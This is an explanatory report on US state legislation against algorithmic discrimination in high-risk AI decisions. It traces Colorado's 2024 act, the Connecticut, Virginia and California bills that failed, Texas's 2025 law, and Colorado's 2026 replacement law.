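# US state bills on high-risk AI and algorithmic discrimination, introduced and enacted

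## What a Colorado-type bill requires and how the model spread

In May 2024 Colorado became the first US state to pass a general law against discrimination by artificial intelligence systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan, a home or medical care. Legislators in other states introduced dozens of similar bills over the next two years, but on a strict definition only Colorado's became law. Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement for it in May 2026, before its main duties applied (CBS News, *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law*). According to *The State of State AI* (Gluck, Do and Rice, 2025), lawmakers in other states had already begun to move from sweeping frameworks to narrower bills.

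For counting purposes, a Colorado-type bill is a stand-alone state bill that covers private businesses' use of AI in important decisions across several sectors and imposes duties to prevent discrimination. This definition excludes bills about hiring software alone and bills about government agencies' own systems.

### Which systems the act covered

A hypothetical online lender with 200 employees and no connection to a bank buys a scoring tool from a software vendor. A Colorado resident applies for a loan, the tool returns a low score, and a loan officer who has seen the score turns the applicant down.

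The analysis under the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) starts with the "consequential decision", defined as one that has a material legal or similarly significant effect on whether a consumer gets something, or on its cost or terms, in any of eight areas: education, employment, lending and other financial services, essential government services, health care, housing, insurance and legal services. Refusing a loan qualifies, and granting it at a higher interest rate could too.

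A "high-risk" system is one that makes such a decision or is a "substantial factor" in making it. An output is a substantial factor if an AI system generated it, it assists in making the decision, and it can alter the outcome. The definition also includes any prediction or recommendation about a consumer that someone uses as a basis for the decision. So the law still applies to the scoring tool even though the loan officer is involved.

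A Colorado-type bill excludes narrow procedural tasks and a list of everyday technologies, including calculators, spreadsheets and spam filters, from its high-risk category. The list excludes less than it appears to, because it exempts these technologies only if they neither make a consequential decision nor are a substantial factor in one, and a tool that does neither would not be high-risk anyway.

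The phrase "substantial factor" caused more trouble than any other in these bills. *U.S. State AI Legislation* (Rice, Francis and Lamont, 2024) places it between a lower threshold, under which a system need only "facilitate" a decision, and a higher one, under which it must be the "controlling factor". The compromise satisfied neither industry representatives, who warned that a low threshold would cover scheduling software, nor civil rights groups, who warned that a high one would let a company avoid the law by having an employee rubber-stamp the system's recommendations.

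### What the vendor and the lender had to do

The act required both the vendor (the "developer") and the lender (the "deployer") to use reasonable care to protect consumers from known or reasonably foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination. It defined that term as unlawful differential treatment or impact that disfavors people because of race, sex, age, disability or another protected characteristic. Because the definition included impact, the law covered systems regardless of intent, as The Colorado Sun (2024) noted. A lender's own testing for bias did not count as discrimination, nor did using a system solely to widen its pool of applicants.

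Most of the vendor's specific duties concerned documents. It had to tell the lender the tool's foreseeable uses and known harmful uses, the type of data used to train it, its known limitations, how the vendor had tested it for performance and bias, and how to use and monitor it. The lender could not see how the tool was built and needed this material for its own paperwork. The vendor also had to post a public summary of its high-risk systems and how it managed their risks. It could withhold trade secrets.

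The lender had more duties. It had to run a risk-management program that was reasonable given its size, the sensitivity of its data and a recognized standard such as the AI Risk Management Framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It had to complete an impact assessment covering the tool's purpose, data, performance measures, discrimination risks and safeguards, and repeat it every year and within 90 days of any substantial modification. It also had to check every year, in a separate review, that the tool was not causing discrimination.

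The lender had to tell the applicant before the decision that a high-risk system would play a part in it. If the lender rejected the application, it had to give the principal reasons, explain how and how much the score contributed, and identify the type and source of the data used. The applicant could correct wrong data, such as an old address or somebody else's debt, and appeal the decision. A person had to review the appeal where technically feasible.

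If the yearly review then shows that the tool has been unlawfully marking down applicants with limited English, the lender has 90 days to notify the state attorney general. If the lender also sends the vendor a credible report, the vendor has 90 days to warn the attorney general and every other known customer.

Only the attorney general could enforce the act, by treating a violation as an unfair trade practice. If a lender had met the act's requirements, the court would presume that it had used reasonable care unless the attorney general proved otherwise (a "rebuttable presumption"). A lender that had violated the act could still defend itself by proving that it had found and cured the violation through user feedback, adversarial testing or internal review, and had otherwise followed a recognized risk framework.

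The applicant could not sue under the act, but older civil rights and lending laws stayed in force, and the presumption had no effect on claims under them. A company could therefore have all its assessments on file, defend itself successfully against the attorney general, and still lose a discrimination suit under those laws.

Other states had a stricter model in an early version of California's AB 2930, which Rice and colleagues compare with Colorado's act. It prohibited companies from using tools that resulted in algorithmic discrimination. This is closer to strict liability, under which a company is liable whatever precautions it took. Industry preferred Colorado's duty of care, while consumer advocates objected that it departed from civil rights standards.

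Colorado's act also let some deployers with fewer than 50 employees skip the risk program, the impact assessment and the public statement. To qualify, they had to use the system as the developer intended, pass on the developer's assessment and not train the system on their own data. The act treated banks and insurers already under comparable rules as compliant.

Polis signed the bill on May 17, 2024, "with reservations". In a letter to lawmakers quoted in Pluribus News' *Colorado blazes trail with AI regulation bill*, he described a "complex compliance regime" and urged them to "significantly improve" the law before it took effect. He feared that a patchwork of state rules would hold back innovation and competition. Route Fifty's *Colorado becomes first state with sweeping artificial intelligence regulations* (2024) reports that the bill was acceptable because of its guardrails, limitations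 and long timeline, since the main duties would not begin until February 1, 2026. According to The Colorado Sun, the Colorado Technology Association objected that rejected applicants could appeal any decision they disliked, since they cannot know whether an algorithm discriminated against them.

### How the text traveled

Much of the Colorado text came from Connecticut. State Senator James Maroney, a Democrat, was planning a multistate group of lawmakers in May 2023, and more than 60 legislators began meeting that September, according to Pluribus News' *Multistate AI working group swells to more than 200 lawmakers*. The idea grew out of earlier state work on privacy laws, when technology companies complained loudly about conflicting rules. Maroney's bill, SB 2, failed in 2024 but became the model for Colorado's. IAPP, the privacy professionals' association, reported that Senator Robert Rodriguez,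 the Colorado sponsor, told colleagues at an April hearing that he had been working with Maroney on the legislation.

The Future of Privacy Forum (FPF), a Washington think tank that gets more than 90 percent of its funding from the private sector, convened the Multistate AI Policymaker Working Group. By October 2024 the group had over 200 members from more than 45 states, according to FPF (2024). Maroney chaired its bipartisan steering committee. Rodriguez also sat on the committee, as did bill sponsors Michelle Maldonado of Virginia, Kristen Gonzalez of New York and Giovanni Capriglione, a Texas Republican.

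According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Multistate AI Policymaker Working Group*, the group's official position was that it did not aim to advance specific proposals, though members might file bills or release draft models on their own initiative. Members went further in an open letter of December 12, 2024. The signatories, more than 60 legislators from 32 states, wrote that they were working together on legislation for 2025 and planned to release "draft models of legislation" by the beginning of January. In the full text published by IAPP, they added that a model by particular lawmakers did not imply endorsement by any other member.

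According to the Consumer Federation of America, a multistate group of legislators held a hearing in January 2025 on a new Connecticut draft, the Texas bill and a draft framework for use in other states. MultiState's *Consumer Protection Bills Addressing Algorithmic Discrimination*, a legislative tracker, reported that members of the group planned to introduce bills in at least a dozen states that year, all sharing the core provisions of the Colorado and Connecticut bills.

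By then FPF was facing criticism. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, had challenged FPF's chief executive, Jules Polonetsky, on social media on January 24 over its role in promoting the legislation, according to the institute's *Cruz calls out nonprofit that received federal grants*. On February 25 Polonetsky announced that FPF would withdraw so that misperceptions about the group would not extend to the rest of its work.

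It is not clear that anyone took over the working group itself. Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy opened a State AI Policy Forum for legislators on September 26, 2025. Stateside's *Navigating AI Policy* described the forum as continuing the working group's efforts, but Pluribus News' *State lawmakers convene to tackle AI policy challenges* called it a new group offering a fresh start. The center's announcement, *The State AI Policy Forum* (Kshirsagar, 2025), does not mention the working group and promises a focus on "knowledge building rather than outcomes".

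### A European import?

The most politically damaging charge against these bills was that they copied the European Union's AI Act. Ball (2025), in *The EU AI Act is Coming to America*, an essay in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, listed ten states with bills or proposals substantially similar to Colorado's and compared Virginia's bill with the EU act. Both single out high-risk uses in much the same sectors and require impact assessments. Virginia's bill also repeated, nearly word for word, the EU's four grounds for treating a system as not high-risk. Ball considered FPF the proximate cause of the bills' rapid spread and doubted that it had been a neutral facilitator.

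This claim has some support. The Colorado act contains two of the same four exclusions, and the one for systems that detect decision-making patterns keeps the European qualification about replacing or influencing a completed human assessment. Like the opponents, Brookings' *States are legislating AI, but a moratorium could stall their progress* (2025), which favors state action, called Colorado's law reminiscent of the EU's.

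Virginia's bill borrowed phrases from the EU AI Act, but *After the Virginia AI Bill Was Vetoed*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, compared the two texts closely and found the differences far more substantial than the shared wording. The EU regulates AI systems as products, so a company with ten high-risk systems must bring each of them up to technical standards. Virginia's bill would have regulated only the organizations. The EU puts most of the burden on developers, while Virginia would have put more of it on the businesses using the tools. European authorities can also pull a system off the market, whereas Virginia's bill would have left enforcement to the state attorney general.

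Some of the shared wording comes from other sources. The definition of AI comes from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, to which the United States belongs. The phrase "legal or similarly significant effects" comes from the EU's privacy regulation, but Rice and colleagues point out that several state privacy laws already used it. Rice and colleagues also trace the exemptions for bias testing and for widening an applicant pool to a model bill from the Lawyers' Committee, an American civil rights organization.

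FPF replied that the organization "does not work to import European-style regulation into US states". Consumer and civil liberties groups mostly made other arguments. In Tech Policy Press' *Debunking Myths About AI Laws*, the Electronic Privacy Information Center and the Consumer Federation of America argued that state laws were necessary because Congress had failed to protect people from technology's harms. Matt Scherer of the Center for Democracy and Technology gave a different account of the Colorado act's origins, telling The Colorado Sun that it came from model legislation "written by an HR tech company". The company, Workday, said it had engaged with lawmakers in Connecticut and other states but not in Colorado. Maroney denied that he was peddling industry-written bills and pointed out to Fortune (2024) that an industry group was buying advertisements against the legislation.

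The evidence that one bill was modeled on another varies by state. It is strong for Connecticut and Colorado, because the sponsors worked together and "substantial factor" first appeared in the Connecticut bill. Privacy World (2025) described Virginia's HB 2094 as based on both the Colorado act and a working group model. The resemblance and Maldonado's seat on the steering committee broadly support that description, but the working group never adopted a text that bound its members. The evidence is less clear for Texas. FPF denied any role in that bill and said Capriglione had worked on it with the Texas Public Policy Foundation, a conservative group. That doesn't settle what he took from his fellow legislators, who had discussed his bill at the January hearing. Shared language is weak evidence of a single author, since state AI bills routinely borrow from one another, as the ACLU (2026) and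 Brown University found in a study of 1,804 state and federal bills.

### From introduction to signature

A bill counts as introduced once a legislator files it, however slim its chances. Senate Bill 24-205 was filed on April 10, 2024, according to the bill history in the Colorado General Assembly's *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The Senate assigned it to the Judiciary Committee, which amended it and sent it on by 3 votes to 2. The full Senate then took it up twice, at second reading for debate and amendment and at third reading for the final vote, and passed it 23 to 11 on May 3.

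The House went through the same steps in five days. Its committee approved the bill 7 to 4, and the full chamber passed it 41 to 22 on May 8. The Senate accepted the House's amendments and passed the bill again, 28 to 7, the same day. The bill went to Governor Polis on May 13, and he signed it on May 17, 37 days after it was introduced.

A governor can also veto a bill that both chambers have passed, as Virginia's Glenn Youngkin did with HB 2094 in March 2025. Far more often, a bill fails earlier because a committee never votes on it or the session ends before the second chamber acts. In some states with two-year legislatures, a bill left unfinished in the first year carries over to the second, so it can appear in both years' totals even though a legislator introduced it only once.

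## Where the bills failed

Connecticut's SB 2, which Colorado had borrowed from, passed the state Senate in 2024, and a much reduced version passed in 2025. Both times the House adjourned without voting on it. Virginia's HB 2094 passed both chambers, but the governor vetoed it. California's AB 1018 passed the Assembly and reached the Senate floor.

### Connecticut in 2024

Senate Democrats passed SB 2 on April 24, 2024, in a party-line vote of 24 to 12. Governor Ned Lamont, also a Democrat, opposed the bill and had turned down a compromise two days earlier. According to Connecticut Public's *Senate Democrats pass AI bill over Lamont's objections* (2024), Lamont thought the bill was premature and could harm the state's technology sector, and that the issue was better left to Congress or a group of states.

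The dispute was over the first seven sections, which set duties for private developers and deployers. According to the state business lobby's account, CBIA's *Sweeping Artificial Intelligence Bill Stalls in House* (2024), a state working group of legislators, academics and industry representatives had agreed on much of the rest, including job training and a ban on deepfake pornography, but not on rules for private companies. The definition of a consequential decision also kept changing, and by the time the Senate voted, it included sentencing and parole.

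Businesses were divided over the bill. The Consumer Technology Association, a trade group with more than 1,000 members, opposed it, while Microsoft and IBM supported it. Maroney said Google had moved from opposed to neutral.

House Speaker Matt Ritter, another Democrat, controlled which bills came to a vote. By holding SB 2 back, he could spare Lamont from openly threatening a veto, which the governor disliked doing. After the Senate vote, Ritter said he was open to calling the bill unless the administration stated outright that Lamont planned a veto. Lamont then told the Connecticut Post that he would veto it. The bill died at midnight on May 8, the same day Colorado's legislature gave final approval to what CBIA called a nearly identical bill.

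The veto threat mattered more than lack of time in the failure of Connecticut's SB 2. Ritter said that some of the session's many failed bills could not be done "because of time", according to Newsday (2024), and the session lasted only three months. But the House had two weeks after the Senate vote, and Colorado took its bill from introduction to final passage in four weeks.

### Connecticut in 2025

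Maroney's second SB 2 was still a Colorado-type bill when it left the General Law Committee in March 2025. The Connecticut Office of Legislative Research's April analysis, *An Act Concerning Artificial Intelligence* (2025), describes duties of reasonable care for developers, deployers and "integrators", which build another company's high-risk system into their own products. The bill was already less strict than Colorado's act in places. A developer had to report discrimination to the attorney general only if it had affected at least 1,000 consumers. An AI output also did not count as a substantial factor if a person had meaningfully considered the data and had the authority to change the result.

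On May 14, the day of the Senate vote, Maroney gave up the core of the bill. In the morning he proposed replacing the mandates with protection from punitive damages for companies that followed a recognized governance framework. That proposal also ran into political trouble, according to Pluribus News' *Conn. Senate passes revised AI bill*, and within hours he removed the sections entirely. Shortly before midnight the Senate passed what remained 32 to 4, with seven of its 11 Republicans in favor.

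The table compares the two versions, using the April analysis, the Connecticut Office of Legislative Research's May analysis of the amended bill, and MultiState's *Connecticut's AI Bill Sheds Major Mandates* (2025).

| Provision | Committee version, March 2025 | Senate version, May 14, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination | Developers, integrators and deployers | Removed |
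| Developer's documentation for deployers | Required | Removed |
| Deployer's risk program, impact assessment and yearly review | Required | Removed |
| Labels on AI-generated content | Required | Removed |
| Notice to the consumer of a high-risk system's role | Required | Kept, and due before the decision |
| Reasons for an adverse decision, and an appeal | Required | Kept |
| Health care providers | Covered | Exempt |
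| Insurance decisions | Covered | Not among the listed decisions |

Within the sectors it still covered, the Senate version would have applied to more decisions than the version it replaced, because it dropped the exception for outputs that a person had meaningfully considered. But it would have imposed fewer duties, and people could have appealed only decisions based on incorrect personal data. If a biased tool had given a loan applicant a low score based on accurate data, the applicant would have received an explanation but no right to appeal.

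CT Mirror (2025) reported that Senator Gary Winfield, a member of the Black and Puerto Rican Caucus, voted for the bill but told colleagues it had "a glaring hole in it". Maroney told Pluribus News that he had prioritized a strong bipartisan vote and was disappointed not to have built a coalition big enough to pass the important parts.

He got that vote, but not the governor's support. Lamont called the changes "constructive" the next day, but the House never took up the bill after he threatened another veto, according to CT Mirror's July 2025 review of the session. The last entry in the official bill history, Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Artificial Intelligence* (2025), places it on the House calendar on May 16, and the session ended on June 4.

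By then the objections went beyond the discrimination duties. CBIA's *AI Regulatory Measure Fails* (2025) argued that human review of adverse decisions would be costly for employers and that any substantive regulation of AI use might drive investment away. Maroney had removed the duty of care, but his opponents still objected to the right of appeal. Connecticut passed an AI law in 2026 through a different bill, SB 5.

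### Virginia's veto

Virginia's HB 2094, sponsored by Delegate Michelle Maldonado, passed both chambers narrowly. According to the history in Plural Policy's *HB 2094* (2025), the House passed it 51 to 47 on February 4, 2025, and the Senate passed it 21 to 19 on February 19. The House accepted the Senate's version the next day, 52 to 46. Governor Glenn Youngkin, a Republican, vetoed the bill on March 24, the last day he could act, and the House sustained the veto on April 2. An override needs two thirds of each chamber, and the bill had never won more than about 53 percent of the vote in either.

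CSIS attributes the veto to Virginia's Republican majority and to the Trump administration's hostility to regulation. The first reason is mistaken because Democrats held both chambers, which is how the bill reached Youngkin.

Virginia's bill had main definitions similar to those in Colorado's act but covered considerably less. WilmerHale's *Comprehensive AI Bill Poised for Governor's Signature in Virginia* (2025) pointed out that the bill covered only systems "specifically intended to autonomously" make a consequential decision or be a substantial factor in one, and that it required the AI output to be the "principal basis" of the decision. Under Colorado's act, the output only had to assist the decision and be capable of altering it.

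The Senate committee's draft, Virginia General Assembly's *House Bill No. 2094* (2025), defined "principal basis" as using an output without human review or involvement, or without "meaningful consideration by a human". Suppose a loan officer sees an applicant's low score, weighs it against the rest of the file and refuses the loan. Colorado's act would have applied to the lender's scoring tool, but Virginia's bill probably would not have. If the officer had simply approved whatever the tool recommended, whether Virginia's bill applied would have depended on how much thought counts as meaningful, which the draft did not define.

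Other wording narrowed the bill further:

- The draft excluded 19 technologies outright, among them databases, anti-fraud tools without facial recognition, and autonomous vehicles. Colorado's exclusions were conditional. A vendor of tenant-screening software in Virginia could have argued that its product was a database.
- It listed access to employment as a covered decision, but its definition of "consumer" left out anyone acting in an employment context. A job applicant's protection was therefore open to dispute.
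- It covered parole and marital status, which Colorado's act did not, but left out essential government services, which Colorado's included.

The duties in Virginia's bill largely followed Colorado's. Deployers would have had to complete an impact assessment before first using a system and before any significant update, but not every year as in Colorado. Systems that conformed to the NIST framework or a similar standard would have been presumed to comply with the related requirements, which CSIS considers more generous than Colorado's treatment of standards. Virginia's bill was stricter in one respect, because it would have required developers of high-risk generative systems to make their synthetic content identifiable.

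CSIS also found broad exemptions for particular actions. One covered internal operations "reasonably aligned with the expectations of the consumer", a phrase that a company could interpret very broadly. Fines would have ranged from $1,000 to $10,000 for intentional violations and been lower for unintentional ones.

In *Governor's Veto* (2025), Virginia Governor Youngkin discusses none of these details. He argues that the bill's "burdensome" framework would slow job creation and investment, fall hardest on startups and small firms without large legal departments, and fail to keep up with a fast-moving industry. He says existing laws on discrimination, privacy, data use and libel already protect consumers, and a 2024 executive order already governs the state's own use of AI.

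### California and New York

The California Assembly passed Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's AB 1018 by 50 to 16 on June 2, 2025, and two Senate committees approved it by 11 to 2 and 5 to 2, according to the California Senate Rules Committee's *AB 1018* (2025). A service workers' union and the advocacy group TechEquity Action sponsored the bill. It required developers to evaluate their systems' performance, gave people affected by automated decisions rights to notice, correction and appeal, and exposed violators to civil liability. Unlike Colorado's act, it applied its notice rules to government agencies as well as businesses.

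In the final hours of the 2025 session, her third year of trying to pass the bill, Bauer-Kahan postponed it to 2026. LAist reported that the delay would leave time for talks with Governor Gavin Newsom and more than 70 opponents. Unlike in Connecticut, she chose the delay herself, and the bill could still pass the following year.

California's AB 1018 returned in August 2026 in a form that OCBC's *Automated decision systems legislation reactivated* (2026) describes as substantially narrowed. The Senate gave it a second reading on August 30 and sent it on for a final vote, with the legislature's deadline for passing bills at the end of August 31. On September 1, GovBuddy's tracking page *AB 1018* (2026) still listed the bill as having passed only the Assembly. That suggests it died on the Senate floor, although a tracker can lag behind a last-minute vote.

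California's SB 420 and New York's S 1169 each passed the state Senate in 2025 and then stalled in the Assembly. Both bills carried over into 2026, but neither has become a law like Colorado's. Kristen Gonzalez, another member of the multistate group, sponsored S 1169.

### The arguments over passage

Lamont, Youngkin and business groups all argued that existing law was enough. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025) urged Youngkin to veto the bill, writing that lawmakers should turn to new rules only where existing ones had proved inadequate. This argument has considerable merit. Since these bills target only *unlawful* discrimination, most of what they require companies to prevent is already illegal.

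Someone who has been turned down for an apartment needs a reason to suspect discrimination before they can use a discrimination law. The notices and explanations in these bills would have given applicants some of the information they need to form that suspicion, and the assessments were meant to catch the problem before anyone had to sue. Lamont's own 2025 bill would have stated that anti-discrimination law applies to AI, which would have settled a legal doubt but given applicants no information about their own cases. Virginia's executive order is no substitute either, because it covers businesses that contract with state agencies, as Ogletree Deakins notes, but not private lenders or landlords without such a contract.

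Supporters had more evidence of harm than evidence that their remedy would work. Maroney cited a University of Washington study in which AI résumé screeners strongly favored white-sounding and male names, and said that eight in ten companies used AI to help make employment decisions. Senator Saud Anwar, a physician, said in the 2024 debate that insurers' algorithms were already denying medical claims within a second of filing. These examples support acting, but they don't show that yearly paperwork would have changed the résumé screeners' scores, and no state had yet put the duties into practice.

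The evidence on cost was also thin. The Chamber of Progress, a coalition backed by dozens of technology companies, estimated that HB 2094 could cost Virginia's AI innovators $290 million, according to CIO Dive. Youngkin's message gave no figure. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce complained that nobody had properly analyzed the effect on smaller businesses. That is a fair criticism of the legislature, but it is also a reason to be cautious about the coalition's estimate.

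CSIS, which considered the bill light by European standards, partly agreed about small firms. It warned that deployers, which bore more of the burden, are usually smaller and less experienced than developers. Its example was a public school struggling through a fifty-page technical standard. The committee draft excluded government bodies, so a public school would have been exempt, but a small private college could have had the same trouble.

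Lamont's main worry was "a patchwork quilt of regulations" in which Connecticut would be stricter than most states and lose companies to them. Ritter agreed, and said at a business forum in June 2025 that he could not support a state of 3.5 million people going first (Krechevsky 2025, *At HBJ event, Lamont, Dem, GOP leaders express skepticism on AI regulation*). But Colorado had passed its act a year earlier, and its duties were then due to begin eight months before those in Connecticut's bill.

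The fear of losing business is harder to dismiss, since a company can choose another state. Connecticut Governor Ned Lamont said in 2024 that he would rather work with a consortium of states. State Senator James Maroney had spent a year building something close to one among legislators, but it could not bind governors. If each governor waits for enough other states to act, none will act. Governor Jared Polis had signed Colorado's bill despite much the same worry.

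Other critics thought the bills did too little. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) welcomed Youngkin's veto in *Virginia Governor Vetoes Weak AI Legislation* (2025), arguing that the bill's loopholes and exemptions would have made it "almost meaningless in practice". This was awkward for an organization that wanted regulation, because the veto left Virginians without even the notices the bill would have required. EPIC said it would work with legislators on a better bill the following year, and it urged other states not to repeat Virginia's mistakes. That concern made sense because legislators were copying so much from one another that the next state could have based its bill on a weak Virginia law.

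Sponsors had trouble finding a text that could become law. The exemptions in Virginia's HB 2094 lost it EPIC's support without winning over the business lobbies or Governor Youngkin. Deletions from Connecticut's bill won over seven Republican senators, but Governor Lamont still opposed it. The two governors belonged to different parties but gave overlapping reasons, and neither limited his objection to a particular clause that a sponsor could have rewritten.

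## The bills that became law, and what they kept

Texas enacted an AI law in 2025, and Colorado and Connecticut followed in 2026. All three laws grew out of Colorado-type bills, and none contains a duty to prevent unintended discrimination. Texas prohibits intentional discrimination, Colorado now requires explanations and human review, and Connecticut requires notices to workers and job applicants.

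### Texas

Giovanni Capriglione, the Texas Republican on the multistate group's steering committee, filed *H.B. No. 1709*, a Colorado-type bill, on December 23, 2024. It imposed a duty of reasonable care on developers, distributors and deployers, and it required yearly impact assessments, a risk-management policy, notice to consumers and a right of appeal.

The bill was stricter than Colorado's act in some ways. It listed 13 kinds of consequential decision, including sentencing, utilities, transportation and voting. It required deployers to stop using a system immediately if they had reason to know that it broke the rules, and it set a minimum fine of $50,000 for leaving a violation uncorrected. But the bill exempted small businesses, and it counted an AI output as a substantial factor only if the output weighed more heavily than anything else in the decision. For example, a lender that gave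 slightly more weight to income than to an AI-generated score would have had no duties.

Fortune (2025) reported that a "furious battle" was brewing over HB 1709, but FastDemocracy's tracking page, *HB 1709*, lists no action after the filing. In March 2025 Capriglione filed a replacement, HB 149, also titled the Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act (TRAIGA). The House passed it 146 to 3 and the Senate 31 to 0, and it took effect on January 1, 2026.

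The Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 149* prohibits a short list of AI uses and has no high-risk category. Nobody may develop or deploy AI with the aim of encouraging suicide, violence or crime, or with the sole intent of infringing constitutional rights or producing child sexual abuse material. Government bodies may not use AI for social scoring. The bill also prohibits developing or deploying a system "with the intent to unlawfully discriminate against a protected class", and adds that a disparate impact "is not sufficient by itself" to demonstrate that intent.

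Suppose a lender's scoring tool gives lower scores to applicants with limited English, though nobody designed it to. Colorado's 2024 act would have required the lender to look for this pattern every year and report it. In Texas the lender has no duty to look, and the pattern alone would not prove a violation, because the Texas act requires intent to discriminate. That act doesn't settle whether a lender that learns of the pattern and keeps using the tool has the required intent.

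This part of Texas's HB 149 covers only intentional discrimination, which leaves out much of the problem that legislators had heard about. The Texas Legislature's official analysis of the bill cites testimony that unchecked AI systems may "inadvertently" perpetuate bias. Intentional discrimination was already illegal, so this part of the law mainly adds enforcement by the state attorney general and penalties of up to $200,000 for a violation that a company cannot cure.

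Under the Texas law, a company has 60 days after a notice from the attorney general to cure a violation, twice as long as in HB 1709. It also has a safe harbor if it discovers the violation through outside feedback, testing or state guidelines, or through its own internal review if it substantially complies with a recognized risk framework. Colorado's comparable defense also required the company to cure the violation, a condition absent from the Texas clause.

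Some of this wording fits the abandoned bill better than the law. HB 149 presumes that a defendant used reasonable care "as required under this chapter", but the chapter no longer requires reasonable care of anyone. HB 149 also keeps the contents of an impact assessment, but only as information the attorney general may request from a company after a consumer complaint: the system's purpose, training data, performance measures, known limitations and safeguards. The company does not have to prepare an assessment beforehand.

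The law also created a "sandbox", in which a company can test an AI system for up to 36 months without some of the licenses it would otherwise need. Participants report to the state every quarter. The state cannot waive the list of prohibited uses for them, so the discrimination clause still applies.

HB 149 is therefore not a Colorado-type law, although it applies to private companies in many sectors. *Texas Legislature Passes Comprehensive AI Bill*, by the law firm Shook, Hardy & Bacon, likewise describes the obligations as "drastically different" despite the similar vocabulary.

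### Colorado's delays and the federal lawsuit

Colorado legislators tried to rewrite their act before it took effect. Senator Robert Rodriguez, its original sponsor, introduced SB 25-318 in April 2025 to narrow it, but the bill died in committee, and a late attempt to postpone the act also failed. At a special session in August, legislators again could not agree on a substitute and instead passed SB 25B-004, which delayed the main duties from February 1 to June 30, 2026.

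States also had to consider federal action against their AI laws. Governor Greg Abbott of Texas signed HB 149 while Congress was debating a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation. In the statement filed with the Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 149* (2025), he instructed agencies to protect the state's federal funding if federal law prohibited enforcement. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strike the moratorium from a budget bill. In December President Trump signed an executive order setting up an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge state laws, and in March 2026 the administration published a National AI Legislative Framework. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg connects the order and the framework to what happened next in Colorado.

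On April 9, 2026, xAI, which develops the Grok language model, sued Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, in federal court. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser*, the company brought six claims under the First Amendment and the Constitution's commerce, due process and equal protection clauses. It alleged that the act forced developers to give up objective truth-seeking and promote the state's views on subjects such as racial justice.

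The Justice Department (2026) announced on April 24 that it had moved to join the suit on xAI's side. It argued that the act violated equal protection for two reasons. First, a company that must prevent unintended disparate impact has to take race and sex into account. Second, the act exempted some uses of AI meant to increase diversity or redress past discrimination, which the department described as permission to discriminate.

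The second part is the more specific objection, because it concerns an exemption that the state chose to write. The first part applies well beyond AI. Colorado's act covered only *unlawful* impact, and federal employment law has recognized liability for disparate impact for decades. If a duty to avoid disparate impact were unconstitutional, laws much older than Colorado's would be vulnerable too.

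No court decided these questions before Colorado changed its law. Scace (2026) reports in *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* that on April 27 a federal court issued a temporary restraining order against enforcement. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler reports that Weiser confirmed he would not enforce the act over the summer. The lawsuit may have hurried legislators, but CBS News noted that they had been working on revisions since Polis signed the act in 2024.

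### What Colorado repealed and what it kept

Governor Polis signed SB 26-189 on May 14, 2026. Rodriguez sponsored it, with cosponsors from both parties. The law follows a draft by the governor's AI Policy Working Group. DCI Consulting's *Colorado Moves to Overhaul its AI Act* describes the draft as a move from governance duties to disclosure, closer to state privacy laws than to the EU's AI Act. This was largely what Polis had wanted since 2024.

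The new law drops the duty of reasonable care, the risk-management program, the impact assessment, the yearly review for discrimination and the duty to report discrimination to the attorney general. It applies to automated decision-making technology (ADMT) instead of "high-risk AI". The new law and the repeal of the old act both take effect on January 1, 2027, but the old act's duties were due to begin six months earlier. Read literally, this left the old duties in force for the second half of 2026, when only the court order and Weiser's promise protected companies from them.

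The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* covers technology that "materially influences" a consequential decision. The technology's output must be more than a trivial factor and must actually affect the outcome, whereas under the 2024 act it only had to be capable of affecting it. If a loan officer sees the technology's low score for an applicant but would have refused the loan anyway, the new law may not apply, and the applicant will have trouble finding out whether it does.

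If it does apply, the lender must give notice before using the tool. A prominent public posting is enough. Within 30 days of refusing the loan, the lender must send the applicant a plain-language description of the decision and the tool's role in it. It must also explain how to find out the tool's name, its developer, and the types and sources of the personal data used. A lender can combine this with the notice that federal credit law already requires, if the combined notice covers everything.

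The applicant can correct wrong data and ask for "meaningful human review", which the law defines more carefully than the 2024 act defined its right of appeal. The reviewer must have training and the authority to override the decision, must consider the underlying evidence, and may not simply default to the tool's output. The applicant can ask for review without finding an error in the data, which Connecticut's 2025 bill would have required. But the lender has to offer review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", rather than whenever it is technically feasible, as under the 2024 act, so it may be able to refuse because of cost.

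Both companies must keep records for at least three years. The vendor must still describe the tool's intended uses, training data and limitations, but the law no longer specifically requires it to explain how it tested for bias.

These rights help individuals more than they help anyone detect a pattern of discrimination. A rejected loan applicant can learn that a score counted against her and ask a person to review the decision, but she cannot see whether the tool marks down people like her more often than others, and the lender no longer has to check.

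The new law strengthens plaintiffs' position in one respect. It confirms that developers and deployers may be liable under the state's existing discrimination laws, requires courts to divide fault between them, and voids contract clauses that shift the cost of a company's own discrimination to the other party. Holland & Knight (2026) advises companies to review their AI vendor contracts immediately because of this provision. The firm also points to new accommodations for health care organizations, insurers, creditors and schools. Most organizations covered by HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, are exempt except when they make employment decisions or decide who gets financial assistance.

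Only the attorney general can enforce the notice and review duties. Until 2030, he must generally give a company 60 days to fix a violation if he thinks it can be fixed, but he can skip the waiting period for knowing or repeated violations. The legislature gave his department $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work would take 0.4 of a full-time employee.

### The dispute over Colorado's rules

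Colorado's attorney general must adopt rules on explanations and human review by January 1, 2027. The Colorado Department of Law filed a draft on August 11, 2026. According to Byte Back (2026), a privacy law blog, the draft set detailed standards for material influence, the contents of an explanation and human review, and extended duties to "midstream" developers. The department issued an interim draft on October 6 and held a hearing on October 26.

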